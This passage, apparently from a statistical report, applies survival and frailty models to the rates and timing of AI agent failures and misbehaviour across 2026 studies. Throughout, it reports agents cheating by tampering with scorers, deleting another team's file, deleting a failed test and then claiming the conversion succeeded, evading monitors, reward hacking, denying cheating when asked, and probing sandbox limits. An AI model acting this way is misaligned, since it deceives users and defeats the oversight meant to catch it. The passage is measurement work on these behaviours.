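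| The same problem at two lengths | Whether length changes early success on individual problems |
| Results at several steps within runs of one length | Whether the hazard rises during runs of that length |

The last kind of data requires the fewest assumptions. If a problem's hazard is constant or falling, the chance of getting through 48 steps must be at least the square of the chance of getting through 24. In the first experiment, the 48-step chance was on average 50 percentage points below that square, so on at least some problems Qwen3-8B accumulated risk faster in the second half of a run than in the first.

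The later steps were not harder in themselves. When Zhao presented steps 25 to 48 as a new problem that started from the correct intermediate result, the error rate in each block of six steps fell to between 1.4% and 4.6%, similar to the rate on a short problem. The rate might have fallen because the new problem had shorter lists or because the model no longer had its earlier reasoning in context.

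A study of misbehavior that used scenarios of different lengths could have the same difficulty. A longer scenario usually includes more instructions and files from the start, which might change an instance's behavior on its first step. Using scenarios with identical openings and recording the step at which each event happens would separate this effect from a change in the hazard during the run.

### Studies that report accelerating failure

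Two other studies from 2026 report that reliability declines faster than a constant hazard would predict. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open models on 396 tasks, totaling 23,392 runs. Average success was 76% on tasks that take a human up to 5 minutes, 60% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52% on longer ones.

To test whether failure accelerates, Khanal and colleagues treated the third group of tasks as four times as long as the first. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks, so a constant hazard would predict 0.758⁴, or 33%, in the third group, but the actual figure was 22%. However, the limits of the two groups differ by at least a factor of six in human time, and a factor of six lowers the prediction to 19%. Even with a factor of four, the predicted rate for DeepSeek V3 is 74%, well below the 85% it achieved. The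 data therefore don't establish that failure accelerates, and the flat average over the two longest groups suggests the opposite.

Khanal and colleagues attribute acceleration to agents persisting in an error after making it. But persistence after the first error cannot change when that error occurs. If the average reliability of each step stayed the same, positive correlation between steps would also make an error-free run more likely.

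Their data do suggest that the longer tasks were harder from the start. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the agent completed the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. Performance also declined at very different rates across kinds of work. Scores that give credit for partial completion fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

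*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) provides better evidence of a rising hazard. It tested nine models on generated tasks of controlled lengths. In one task, an agent had to follow a hidden chain and could find each link only by inspecting the one before. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87% of 8-step chains but only 13% of 16-step chains, for which a constant hazard would predict 76%. However, the percentages look like they come from about 15 runs each, and some are erratic, with Qwen2.5-7B succeeding on 7% of 4-step chains and 33% of 16-step chains.

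Across all of Mittal's tasks, geometric decay, which means a constant hazard per step, was the best of three candidate curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But Mittal argues that the hazard rises within runs, because average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This average appears to include steps after the first error, so it doesn't measure the hazard of a first failure. Even with a constant 5% hazard per step, average accuracy over 30 steps would fall from 76% in the first third to 27% in the last if agents never recovered from an error.

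Mittal's projections for longer tasks also show how pooling can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. They put average success at 42% for 8-step tasks, 36% for 15 steps, 30% for 30 steps and 24% for 100 steps. A single curve with the average per-step reliability of 0.61 would give only 2% at 8 steps, so the projections presumably average many curves. The pooled hazard falls from about 2.2% per step between 8 and 15 steps to 0.3% between 30 and 100, even though each curve has a constant hazard under the geometric law.

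Declines in performance could depend on an agent's context as well as on the number of steps. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, separate the number of steps a task requires from the amount of text a model can attend to at once, because either can change without the other. In Mittal's experiments, giving agents a shortened history made success fall faster with the number of steps. Zhao found that longer inputs hurt performance. A survival model that measures exposure in steps should therefore include the length and content of the context as known features.

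### A 20-step test of patience

Bogdanov and colleagues followed agents step by step, which avoids comparing different tasks. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two, to a run of 20 steps. The rules explicitly allowed an agent to claim the smaller reward early, so the event was impatience or inconsistency, not misbehavior.

The experiment used eight older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and produced 84,540 runs. The paper reports that 17.6% of runs ended early. Its count of 14,025 early claims is 16.6% of the total, so the higher figure is probably an average across experimental conditions. About 6.2% of agents claimed the reward at the first opportunity. The hazard averaged about 0.7% per step over the remaining 19 steps.

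Bogdanov and colleagues fitted a discrete-time hazard model to the claims:

log(h(t)/(1 − h(t))) = αₜ + βx

The term αₜ has a separate value for every step, so the baseline can have any shape. The features x include the model, the persona in the prompt, and whether agents could see what their peers were doing. Each feature multiplies the odds of a claim by the same factor at every step. Compared with an adult persona, a child persona multiplied the odds by 8.65 and a senior persona by 5.60. Requiring agents to question themselves before acting raised the odds by 10%.

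Agents waited to the end about as often when they could see their peers' actions (82.7% of runs) as when they couldn't (82.2%), with an odds ratio of 0.99. Among agents that could see their peers and claimed early, about 5% of explanations cited what the others had done. This is only weak evidence against contagion, because most peers were waiting. Seeing a peer claim might have made some agents more likely to claim, while seeing peers wait made others more patient, leaving the overall rate unchanged.

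The pooled hazard does not show the large differences between models. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 had an early spike, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had one early peak and one late peak. A single frailty multiplier per model could not reproduce these shapes.

The counts of early claims still give a rough estimate of how much the models differed overall. Early claims with a classified explanation ranged from 15 for GPT-4o-mini to 4,545 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. If each model made an eighth of the runs, their cumulative hazards over the 20 steps had a θ of about 1. With only eight models, the true value could easily be half or twice that. The estimate also applies only to impatience in one artificial game.

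Combining the eight models with 64 sets of conditions gives 512 cells of about 165 runs each. A more careful analysis could give each cell its own frailty. The variance of these frailties would measure how much cells differ after accounting for the model and the conditions, for example because one model reacts unusually strongly to the child persona. The published analysis has no such term and treats runs in the same cell as independent after accounting for the known features. If cells differ in other ways, its p-values are too small, which matters most for modest effects such as the 10% increase from self-questioning.

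### Conversations in which hazards were not proportional

Li and colleagues asked nine models 700 questions and followed each correct answer with up to eight challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagree. They recorded when the first wrong answer occurred. Their data covered 36,951 turns.

They first used a Cox model, the standard regression for survival data, which assumes that each feature multiplies the hazard by a factor that stays constant over time. A test rejected this assumption for abrupt changes in meaning from one prompt to the next (p = 0.03). When they let the effects of these changes differ between models, the test also rejected the assumption for those differences (p = 0.003).

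Unmodeled frailty is one possible cause. The study's four broad difficulty levels would not capture all of the variation in how hard the questions are. The measured effect of abrupt prompts would then shrink over time, as the pooled effect of internet access did in the earlier example, even if the effect on any one question stayed constant.

The effect itself could also change between rounds. A model might become used to pressure, or react differently to an insult in round two than in round seven. Frailty would make the effect appear to shrink, but the published p-values do not show whether it grew or shrank. Since up to nine models answered each question, researchers could add a frailty for each question and see whether the violation disappeared. This frailty would describe questions, as in Zhao's work, not releases.

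Li and colleagues prefer an accelerated failure time model, in which a feature stretches or compresses the time to failure instead of multiplying the hazard. Frailty could help explain why this model works better. In it, an unmeasured feature that is unrelated to the measured ones mostly adds noise to the failure times without shifting the estimated effects of the measured features.

However, the published comparison is not strong evidence for this. It uses the Brier score, the average squared error of a predicted probability, for which 0 is perfect and predicting 50% every time gives 0.25. By the eighth round the Cox models scored about 0.45, which suggests a problem with the predictions beyond a modest violation of proportional hazards. One of the accelerated models scored 0.000, so it predicted almost perfectly which conversations would survive, but its inputs summarized whole conversations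 and may have revealed how long each one lasted.

The same problem could affect the study's most surprising finding, that gradual change over a conversation protects against failure. Longer conversations have more time to accumulate change, so total change would appear protective in a model that uses it, even if it had no effect.

### Timing unsafe actions

The few studies that time unsafe actions provide less detail about the hazard. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) examined 170 test runs that a judge had labeled unsafe, from 12 models. In 93 of them (55%), the earliest unsafe behavior came within the model's first two turns. Irregular's incidents usually came after hundreds of turns. Differences between the tests probably explain much of this gap, since many of the unsafe runs in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* involved an attacker pressuring the agent.

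The 55% figure is also not enough to establish that the hazard falls. It leaves out the safe runs, which contribute exposure but no events, and it depends on how long the runs lasted. If every run had three turns and the hazard were low and constant, about two-thirds of first unsafe actions would come in the first two turns.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) models the path towards a violation as a Markov chain, in which the chance of moving to each state depends only on the current state. The states track how much sensitive data the agent has seen, how powerful its tools have become, and whether its actions can be undone. All the agents in its experiments eventually reached a violation if nobody intervened. This may partly reflect the method, because a Markov chain will always end in a violation if one can be reached from every other state.

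*SafetyDrift* also found sharp "points of no return" in some types of task but not others. The basic shared frailty model cannot represent this difference because it uses a single baseline shape for all tasks. An analyst could estimate a separate baseline for each type of task while keeping one frailty per release.

Turns and hours may be poor time scales for measuring unsafe actions, because an agent can work for a long time without facing a decision that matters for safety. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a study of agents that overlook safety constraints, counts safety-critical opportunities instead. It defines the hazard as the chance of a first violation at each opportunity, given what has happened so far. If this chance is always at least ε, the probability of no violation after n opportunities is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, at most 5% of instances would have no violation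 after 300 opportunities.

That bound holds only if every instance's hazard stays above the same positive minimum. Gamma frailty allows no such minimum, because some releases have a frailty close to zero. If the hazard averages 1% per opportunity across releases and θ = 2, about 38% of instances would get through 300 opportunities without a violation.

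## Experiments on whether instances of one model fail together

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested whether two agents fail together more often when they run the same model. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting results, and in August 2026 they gave 18,000 missions to pairs of agents. The missions were retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Fixed code scored every agent, and an agent failed if it broke any hard rule of its task. They therefore measured task failure rather than misbehavior, and their results are evidence about whether failures cluster within a model, but not about when failures occur.

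In each mission, agent A handed its work to agent B. Agent A always ran Mistral Small 24B, a mid-sized open model. Agent B ran the same model in 6,000 missions, the smaller Ministral 8B from the same vendor in another 6,000, and Google's Gemma 3 12B in the rest.

### Reading the 2×2 table

When both agents ran Mistral Small, the missions divided as follows:

| | B failed | B passed |
|---|---|---|
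| A failed | 2,177 | 189 |
| A passed | 52 | 3,582 |

At least one agent failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of these (90.0%). Both failed on 36.3% of all missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent.

The odds ratio measures the strength of this association. When A failed, B failed 2,177 times and passed 189 times, so the odds of B failing were about 11.5 to 1. When A passed, the odds were 52 to 3,582, or about 1 to 69. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 793. Bhardwaj and colleagues add a half to every cell, which keeps the ratio finite if a cell is empty, and get 784. Its natural logarithm is 6.66, with a 95% interval from 6.38 to 7.00. If the agents were independent, the odds ratio would be 1 and its logarithm 0.

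The log odds ratio fell to 4.88 when B ran Ministral and 4.67 when it ran Gemma, which comes from a different vendor. The simpler overlap figure was 90.0% for two copies of Mistral Small, 73.5% with Ministral and 79.5% with Gemma. It was lower with Ministral than with Gemma because Ministral failed 51% of its missions, compared with 37% for the other two models, and so often failed alone. The odds ratio is much less sensitive to such differences in failure rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues chose to emphasize the odds ratio only after seeing that the two measures ranked Ministral and Gemma in opposite orders, but the measure they had registered also showed a stronger association for two copies of one model than for models from different vendors.

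### Shared weights, a shared mission and a handoff

Two agents in a handoff can fail together because they have the same weights, face the same mission, or because the second receives bad output from the first. To help separate these causes, Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran two smaller experiments, one with two agents working in parallel and one with three agents voting. In both, the agents worked on the same mission without seeing each other's output. The table shows log odds ratios for the pair whose second model changed. The values without a handoff follow from the differences between conditions that the paper reports.

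| Arrangement | Same model | Same vendor | Different vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | 6.7 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Two agents in parallel | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Two of three voting agents | 5.0 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Even models from different vendors that never saw each other's work had a log odds ratio of about 3 for failing together, which is an odds ratio of about 20. Most of this probably comes from the mission, since some missions are hard for any model, though the models may also have learned from similar data. Without a handoff, using the same model adds 1.7 to 2.1 to the log odds ratio, which multiplies the odds ratio by about six to eight. A handoff adds roughly 1.5 more compared with working in parallel. This split is approximate, and Bhardwaj and colleagues do not claim to have fully separated the mechanisms.

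In another of their experiments, Grok 4.5, a much stronger model, took A's place and failed only 1.7% of missions. B still ran Mistral Small, but its failure rate fell from 37% to 5.9%. In frailty model terms, part of the association between A's and B's failures in the handoff is contagion.

In the voting experiment, two of the three agents served as a control by running Mistral Small in every condition, while the third agent's model changed. The log odds ratio for the unchanged pair was 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 in the three conditions. None of 15 statistical comparisons found a significant difference, so a change in the mix of missions or in the provider's service probably doesn't explain the main result. The control could still miss a problem that affected only the replaced agent.

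A small vendor effect is plausible in the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, although they conclude that the model matters and that the vendor does not once the models differ. Changing the vendor as well as the model lowered the log odds ratio by 0.21 in the handoff, 0.50 in the vote and 0.48 in parallel, and only the parallel reduction was significant. The average of the three, weighted by precision, is 0.33, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.6. But each vendor condition used only one replacement model, and Ministral was also weaker than the model it replaced, so the experiment provides little evidence about vendors in general.

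### Why co-failure on one mission does not give θ

The frailty variance θ measures how much the overall hazard differs between releases. Co-failure on identical missions is a separate quantity, and either can be large while the other is zero.

Suppose every release fails on exactly the same 40% of missions. Two instances with the same mission always fail or pass together, so their odds ratio is infinite. But θ is zero because every release has the same overall failure rate, and two instances with different missions fail independently. Now suppose that releases have very different failure rates, but failures within each release are random and don't depend on the mission. Then θ is large, but two instances of the same release with the same mission have an odds ratio of 1.

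The experiment resembles the first case more than the second. As agent B, the three models failed 37.2%, 50.8% and 36.9% of missions. A failure probability p corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − p), which gives 0.46, 0.71 and 0.46. The squared coefficient of variation of these values, which is their variance divided by the square of their mean, gives a rough estimate of θ, 0.07. Three models are far too few for a reliable estimate, but this one is consistent with an odds ratio of 784.

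Two copies of Mistral Small supply only one draw of Z, so they can't be used to estimate θ, but they can be used to test conditional independence. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how strongly each agent's failure on one mission predicted its failure on the next, and the largest correlation was 0.055. So once an analyst knows a model's overall failure rate, its failure on one mission barely helps predict whether it will fail on the next, different mission. But conditional independence fails badly for two instances on the same mission.

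A frailty model for this experiment would need a factor for each mission and another for each combination of model and mission, because each model has its own weak spots. These extra factors matter a great deal when many instances meet the same trap, such as the fictional target in Irregular's test whose name matched a real domain, but little when 1,000 instances do unrelated jobs. The experiment used a low randomness setting, which makes two runs of one model on the same prompt more alike. A higher setting would probably weaken the association.

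### More data can make a wrong model more confident

Bhardwaj and colleagues object to certifying a system's reliability with a fitted model of dependence, and their objection also applies to shared frailty models. In their example, each of three agents succeeds on 60% of missions, and any two succeed together on 46.5%. They fit a standard model in which one hidden, normally distributed factor affects all three agents. It implies that all three succeed together on 39.2% of missions. A gamma frailty model that matches the same figures has θ = 1.9 and also gives 39.2%.

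The true figure could be much lower. All three agents might succeed on 33.0% of missions and all fail on 26.5%, while each of the three pairs succeeds without the third agent on 13.5%. The individual and pairwise success rates would then be the same as before, so an analyst who sees only those rates cannot tell the two possibilities apart, however many missions the agents run.

When the fitted model is wrong, more data narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value, 39.2%, so the interval eventually excludes the true one. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated this with a lower bound that should be at or below the true value 95% of the time. The bound met that condition in 36% of simulations with 250 missions and 1% with 2,000. When the fitted model was correct, the bound met it in 94% to 96% of simulations at every sample size.

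The same problem can arise with fleet data. In the earlier comparison, a few badly flawed releases and a gamma distribution produced incident counts with the same mean and variance but different distributions. An analyst who fitted only the mean and variance would miss the difference. Comparing the whole distribution of counts with the model's prediction would help, but only with enough releases.

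### A bound that assumes no dependence structure

Bhardwaj and colleagues instead propose a certificate that gives a lower bound on the chance that all agents succeed. They compute the bound with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best or worst case under constraints. It is the lowest chance under any joint pattern of successes and failures consistent with the measured rates, within their margins of error. With 95% confidence, the true chance is at least this high.

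One experiment ran four instances of Mistral Small on 717 missions, and all four succeeded on 53.3% of them. The certified minimum for this joint success rate was 24.6% using only the success rates of individual agents and pairs. Adding the rates for groups of three raised it to 41.2%. With only individual success rates, the minimum would be zero whenever the four agents had an average success rate of 75% or less.

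The certificate allows any relationship among the agents' failures, but it requires missions to be independent draws from one distribution. It applies only to the missions, model versions and arrangement the analyst measured. The number of patterns doubles with each added agent, so the full calculation is impossible for a fleet of 1,000.

Instances of the same release share a frailty, so only releases count as independent draws, which limits how tight a bound can be without further assumptions. Suppose a developer has run ten releases for a month each, and none had ten or more incidents. Without further assumptions, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the next release's chance of such a month is below 26%. A frailty model could give a much lower figure by using the number and timing of the incidents that did occur. But that figure would depend on the assumed shape of the frailty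 distribution in a range where the developer has no data.

Unlike the certificate, the frailty model also predicts how much a first incident should raise the expected hazard of the other 999 copies, how the risk grows over a longer run, and how much the next release may differ. But the analyst has to assume a frailty distribution, a baseline hazard and conditional independence, any of which could be wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues report their own fitted model beside the certificate as a diagnostic, not a guarantee. A frailty model could also serve as a diagnostic in a safety case, while still guiding decisions such as when to pause a fleet.

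A second certificate lets an operator check the results after every mission and stop at any time. It works like a series of bets that the next mission will succeed, starting with a stake of 1, at odds that would be fair if the success rate were exactly at the required threshold. The operator issues the certificate if the stake reaches 20. If the chance of success, given the record so far, never exceeds the threshold, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

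Shared frailty limits what we can infer from this certificate. In an extreme example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, all missions succeed or all fail, with equal probability. The average success rate is 50%, but the system passes a 50% threshold half the time. If we treat each outcome as a different release, the certificate is correct for the release that earned it but gives no information about the next one.

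### Correlated errors across different models

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, cite earlier findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than their error rates would predict. They compare 38 models on ten families of benchmarks to find which pairs do this most. Their results are evidence about how to group models, and the event they measure is a wrong answer.

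Tieman and Markou compare models by how well their responses compress together. If two texts have similar structure, a compression program can store them together in less space than it needs for both separately. They apply this to responses to 100 open-ended prompts, then remove the part of the similarity that text length and character frequency would explain. Pairs of models with less similar structure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmark families, after adjusting for ability and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22. Groups of five models selected for this diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than groups of similar ability.

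Compression could help an operator estimate ρ, the correlation between the frailties of different releases, which is very hard to infer from rare incidents. It needs only ordinary responses, so it might show which releases to treat as related. But Tieman and Markou leave tool-using agents to future work, and models that give the same wrong answers may not share a tendency to misbehave.

Attacks provide evidence closer to misbehavior. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) describes a public competition in which people tried to make agents break their rules, for example by getting them to post passwords on social media. Between 15% and 50% of attacks also worked on other models. A single attack could therefore cause incidents across several releases, and grouping incidents by release would miss their shared cause.

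### A rough θ from cheating rates

Estimating θ for misbehavior requires many releases that face the same tasks. The security startup Gray Swan published such data in December 2026 in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan ran each test variant five times, and that cheating included tampering with the scorer or crossing a forbidden boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

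These rates are evidence about grouping but not about timing, since they do not show when in a run the cheating began. The two sources give exact rates for 12 of the 20 models. The last column gives a rough estimate of Z, which is each cumulative hazard divided by the average for those 12 models.

| Release | Runs with cheating | Cumulative hazard | Estimated Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.008 | 0.03 |
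| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 0.011 | 0.04 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 0.042 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 0.042 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 0.083 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 0.152 | 0.57 |
| Lowest open-weight model | 16.6% | 0.182 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 0.206 | 0.77 |
| Highest Gemini 4 model | 19.5% | 0.217 | 0.81 |
| Highest open-weight model | 44.1% | 0.582 | 2.2 |
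| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 0.711 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.989 | 3.7 |

The variance of the last column is 1.4, and fitting a gamma distribution by maximum likelihood gives almost the same θ. A θ of 1.4 corresponds to a cross-ratio of 2.4.

The 12 models include both ends of the ranking, which could distort the estimate. The ranges Faisal reports for the other eight would put θ for all 20 models between about 0.9 and 1.8. Judging by the confidence interval Faisal reports for Claude Opus 5.5 (1.2% to 7.8%), removing chance variation within each model's runs would lower the estimate by only about 0.04. The small number of releases matters more. With 12 independent releases and a true θ of 1.4, estimates would usually fall between about 0.7 and 2.8. The real uncertainty is larger because some releases are closely related.

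The conversion to cumulative hazards also assumes that all 25 scenarios are equally likely to elicit cheating. If Gemini 3.8 Flash always cheated in some scenarios and never in others, no single hazard would describe it. Results for each scenario would show whether one multiplier per release fits the data.

The same calculation gives a much smaller θ, 0.06, for a different test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. The rates were 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

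The choice of developers doesn't explain the difference, because the five OpenAI and Anthropic releases in the Gray Swan table give about 1.3 on their own. The institute tested an earlier set of releases on different tasks, and it counted attempts such as searching the web for answers or attacking systems outside the task. If most of the models it tested tended to take the same shortcuts, their rates would be similar even if they differed more elsewhere. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked, so an operator could not rely on agents to report their own misbehavior.

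Training may account for some of the differences between releases. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts and found reward hacking rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rates varied sharply with the models' post-training.

Even the ranking of releases can change from one test to another. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1% in Gray Swan's test, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5 on another benchmark. In one of that benchmark's scenarios, adding a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

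These results are tentative, but they conflict with the assumption that each release has one fixed multiplier. Fable 5.1's cumulative hazard was about twice that of Fable 5.2 without the added sentence and about ten times that of Fable 5.2 with it. An estimate of θ from tests that agents recognize as tests could therefore be far from the value in ordinary use.

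## Records of misbehavior in deployed agents

Agents in real deployments have less reason to suspect a test, so records of their behavior should better reflect ordinary use. None of the records below has all five things an analyst needs to fit a shared frailty model: a definition of the event, the exposure of every instance (including those that never misbehaved), the time of each first event, labels for the release and the deployment, and the reason observation ended.

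### Transluce's study of 8,600 coding sessions

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) looked for two kinds of misbehavior in about 8,600 real coding sessions. Somewhat more than half of the sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset of developers working with coding agents. The rest came from the use of coding agents at Transluce, which produced the study and makes tools for analyzing what agents do.

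In monitor evasion, an agent weakens a monitoring or review process without the user's permission. In overselling, an agent makes overconfident, misleading or false statements about its work. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set.

A language model judged each session against a written rubric. It marked a case as severe if the misbehavior was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight to production.

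| Share of sessions | SWE-chat | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Monitor evasion, any severity | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Overselling, any severity | 34.7% | 5.7% |

Chance does not explain the gap. The judge assessed 3,671 Transluce sessions for monitor evasion, and even if the reported 0.0% is one severe case rounded down, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the rate is only about 0.15%.

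Different weights are also unlikely to explain the whole gap between the SWE-chat and Transluce rates. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives separate SWE-chat rates for six Claude releases. The lowest rates were 6.0% for monitor evasion at any severity (Opus 4.5) and 17.4% for overselling (Opus 4.7). Transluce's overall rates were well below both. Weights alone could explain the gap only if Transluce's agents ran on releases that behaved much better than all six.

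The distribution of severe cases among users also suggests that the deployment matters. One SWE-chat user had 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion, and no other user had more than six. Without that user's cases, the severe rate falls from 1.9% to about 1.1%. Zhang's team suggests that this user's sessions stood out because their explicit rules for code review gave the agents more rules to break.

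Many other sessions required no monitoring or review, so an agent had nothing to evade and the session added no exposure for this event. Transluce's low rate could therefore mean that its agents were better behaved or that they had less to evade. Counting the times a review rule applied, instead of sessions, would help distinguish these explanations.

The same problem makes it unsafe to compare models. Zhang's team warns that each model handled a different, non-random set of tasks. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 oversold at almost the same rate (34.3% and 34.5%), but Opus 4.6 evaded monitoring in 16.0% of sessions, compared with 6.0% for Opus 4.5. This could be a real difference between the releases, or users with strict review rules may have happened to prefer Opus 4.6.

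Some of the samples are also small. The overselling rate for Opus 4.7 comes from 46 sessions, so its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 31%. An estimate of θ from these six rates would combine differences between users, tasks and weights with a good deal of random variation.

The published results show how many sessions contained each behavior but not when it first occurred. The SWE-chat transcripts are public, so other researchers could work out the timing. They would also need to find out why sessions ended. Some ended prematurely, and if users gave up because the agent was behaving badly, the censoring is related to the risk of misbehavior.

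### Trouble that recurs in the same repository

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. More than a quarter of the sessions come from SWE-chat, so its data partly overlap with Transluce's.

Their event is a breakdown that becomes visible when a developer objects to or corrects what the agent did, which is much broader than misbehavior. Of the 16,118 episodes they found, 27% involved misreading what the developer wanted and 18% involved faulty code. Agents broke an explicit constraint in 38% of episodes and misreported their own work in 23%, and these two categories are closer to misbehavior. An episode can belong to more than one category.

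The study's best evidence on grouping comes from consecutive sessions in the same repository. The chance of a breakdown was 51.9% if the previous session had one and 33.6% if it did not. If the repository is the group and every session has the same exposure, a gamma frailty model with θ of about 0.55 reproduces both figures.

That θ describes differences between repositories, many of which may have nothing to do with the agents. Some developers complain more readily than others, and some hold longer sessions. A fault in the project can also cause problems in each new session until somebody repairs it. Malformed commands and similar operating errors were especially likely to recur. When two consecutive sessions both had breakdowns and the first included an operating error, the second was about four times as likely as expected to include one too.

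The data are of little use for estimating how much releases differ. Most sessions come from a logging tool that does not record which model the agent used. In SWE-chat, Claude models produced 94.9% of the labeled responses, and Tang and colleagues considered the remaining variation too small for a meaningful comparison.

The study could provide some information about timing, because each episode includes quotations with turn numbers. But a developer may object several turns after the action, or fix the problem without objecting. Tang and colleagues expect their logs to capture broken constraints more completely than minor coding errors, which developers often repair themselves.

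Over the study period, from February 2025 to April 2026, breakdowns per user turn became less common, while broken constraints and misreporting made up a growing share of them. A model fitted to the whole period would need to include calendar time, or its estimated repository effects could partly reflect when the sessions took place.

### OpenAI's replays of real tasks

Zhang's team says a fair comparison of models would require replaying the same tasks with each one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind. For 54,218 tasks from past internal use of its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn, then had both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra produce that turn while another language model simulated their tools' responses.

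A monitor graded each turn for severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means misaligned behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's turns (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%) at severity 3, and none at severity 4.

Sol's rate was 2.1 times Astra's, with a 95% interval from about 1.4 to 3.2 if the flags are independent. Both releases had the same tasks, so the difference cannot come from users giving them different work. The two rates give a rough θ of 0.25, but two releases are only two draws of Z, so this is a very poor estimate for releases in general. OpenAI trained Astra to be better aligned than Sol, and this deliberate improvement belongs among the known features in x if the analyst wants θ to describe unexplained differences.

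Some of the difference could come from detection. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe misbehavior but only 42% of Astra's, their true rates of severe misbehavior would be equal. Astra also showed signs of suspecting an evaluation in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding tasks where either model showed such signs left the gap about the same size, so stated suspicion does not explain it.

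The replays contain no information about timing within a run because each model produced only one turn per task. They would also miss misbehavior that develops over hundreds of turns, as it did in Irregular's tests.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI also measured how often 20 categories of behavior occurred in real traffic, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, dated between August 2025 and March 2026. The categories include disallowed content, such as sexual material, and misaligned actions, such as deceiving users about tool use. These data are useful for studying how misbehavior groups by release because the exposure is known and the release is recorded.

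Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 of the 20 categories. If each category had its own gamma frailty and the two releases were independent draws, a θ of about 0.2 would produce changes this large in about half of the categories. Chance variation in the rarer categories would account for some of the changes, so the true θ could be lower. It could also be higher if related releases resemble each other more than independent draws do.

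In the same study, Williams and colleagues used replays to predict that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and production environments. The Codex replays may therefore be more reliable for comparing how often the two releases misbehave than for estimating either release's rate in deployment.

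OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal deployment that OpenAI paused because a model built for long tasks kept looking for ways around the limits of its sandbox. The group likelihood can handle the censoring caused by the pause if the data include the events that led to it. But OpenAI published examples rather than event counts and did not report exposure. It also retrained the model and added safeguards before restoring access, so the deployment after the pause is in effect a new release.

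### An interval for Anthropic's incident rate

In a July 2026 review, Anthropic found three incidents, which involved six of 141,006 runs. The runs were tests rather than ordinary deployments, but the systems that Claude broke into were real.

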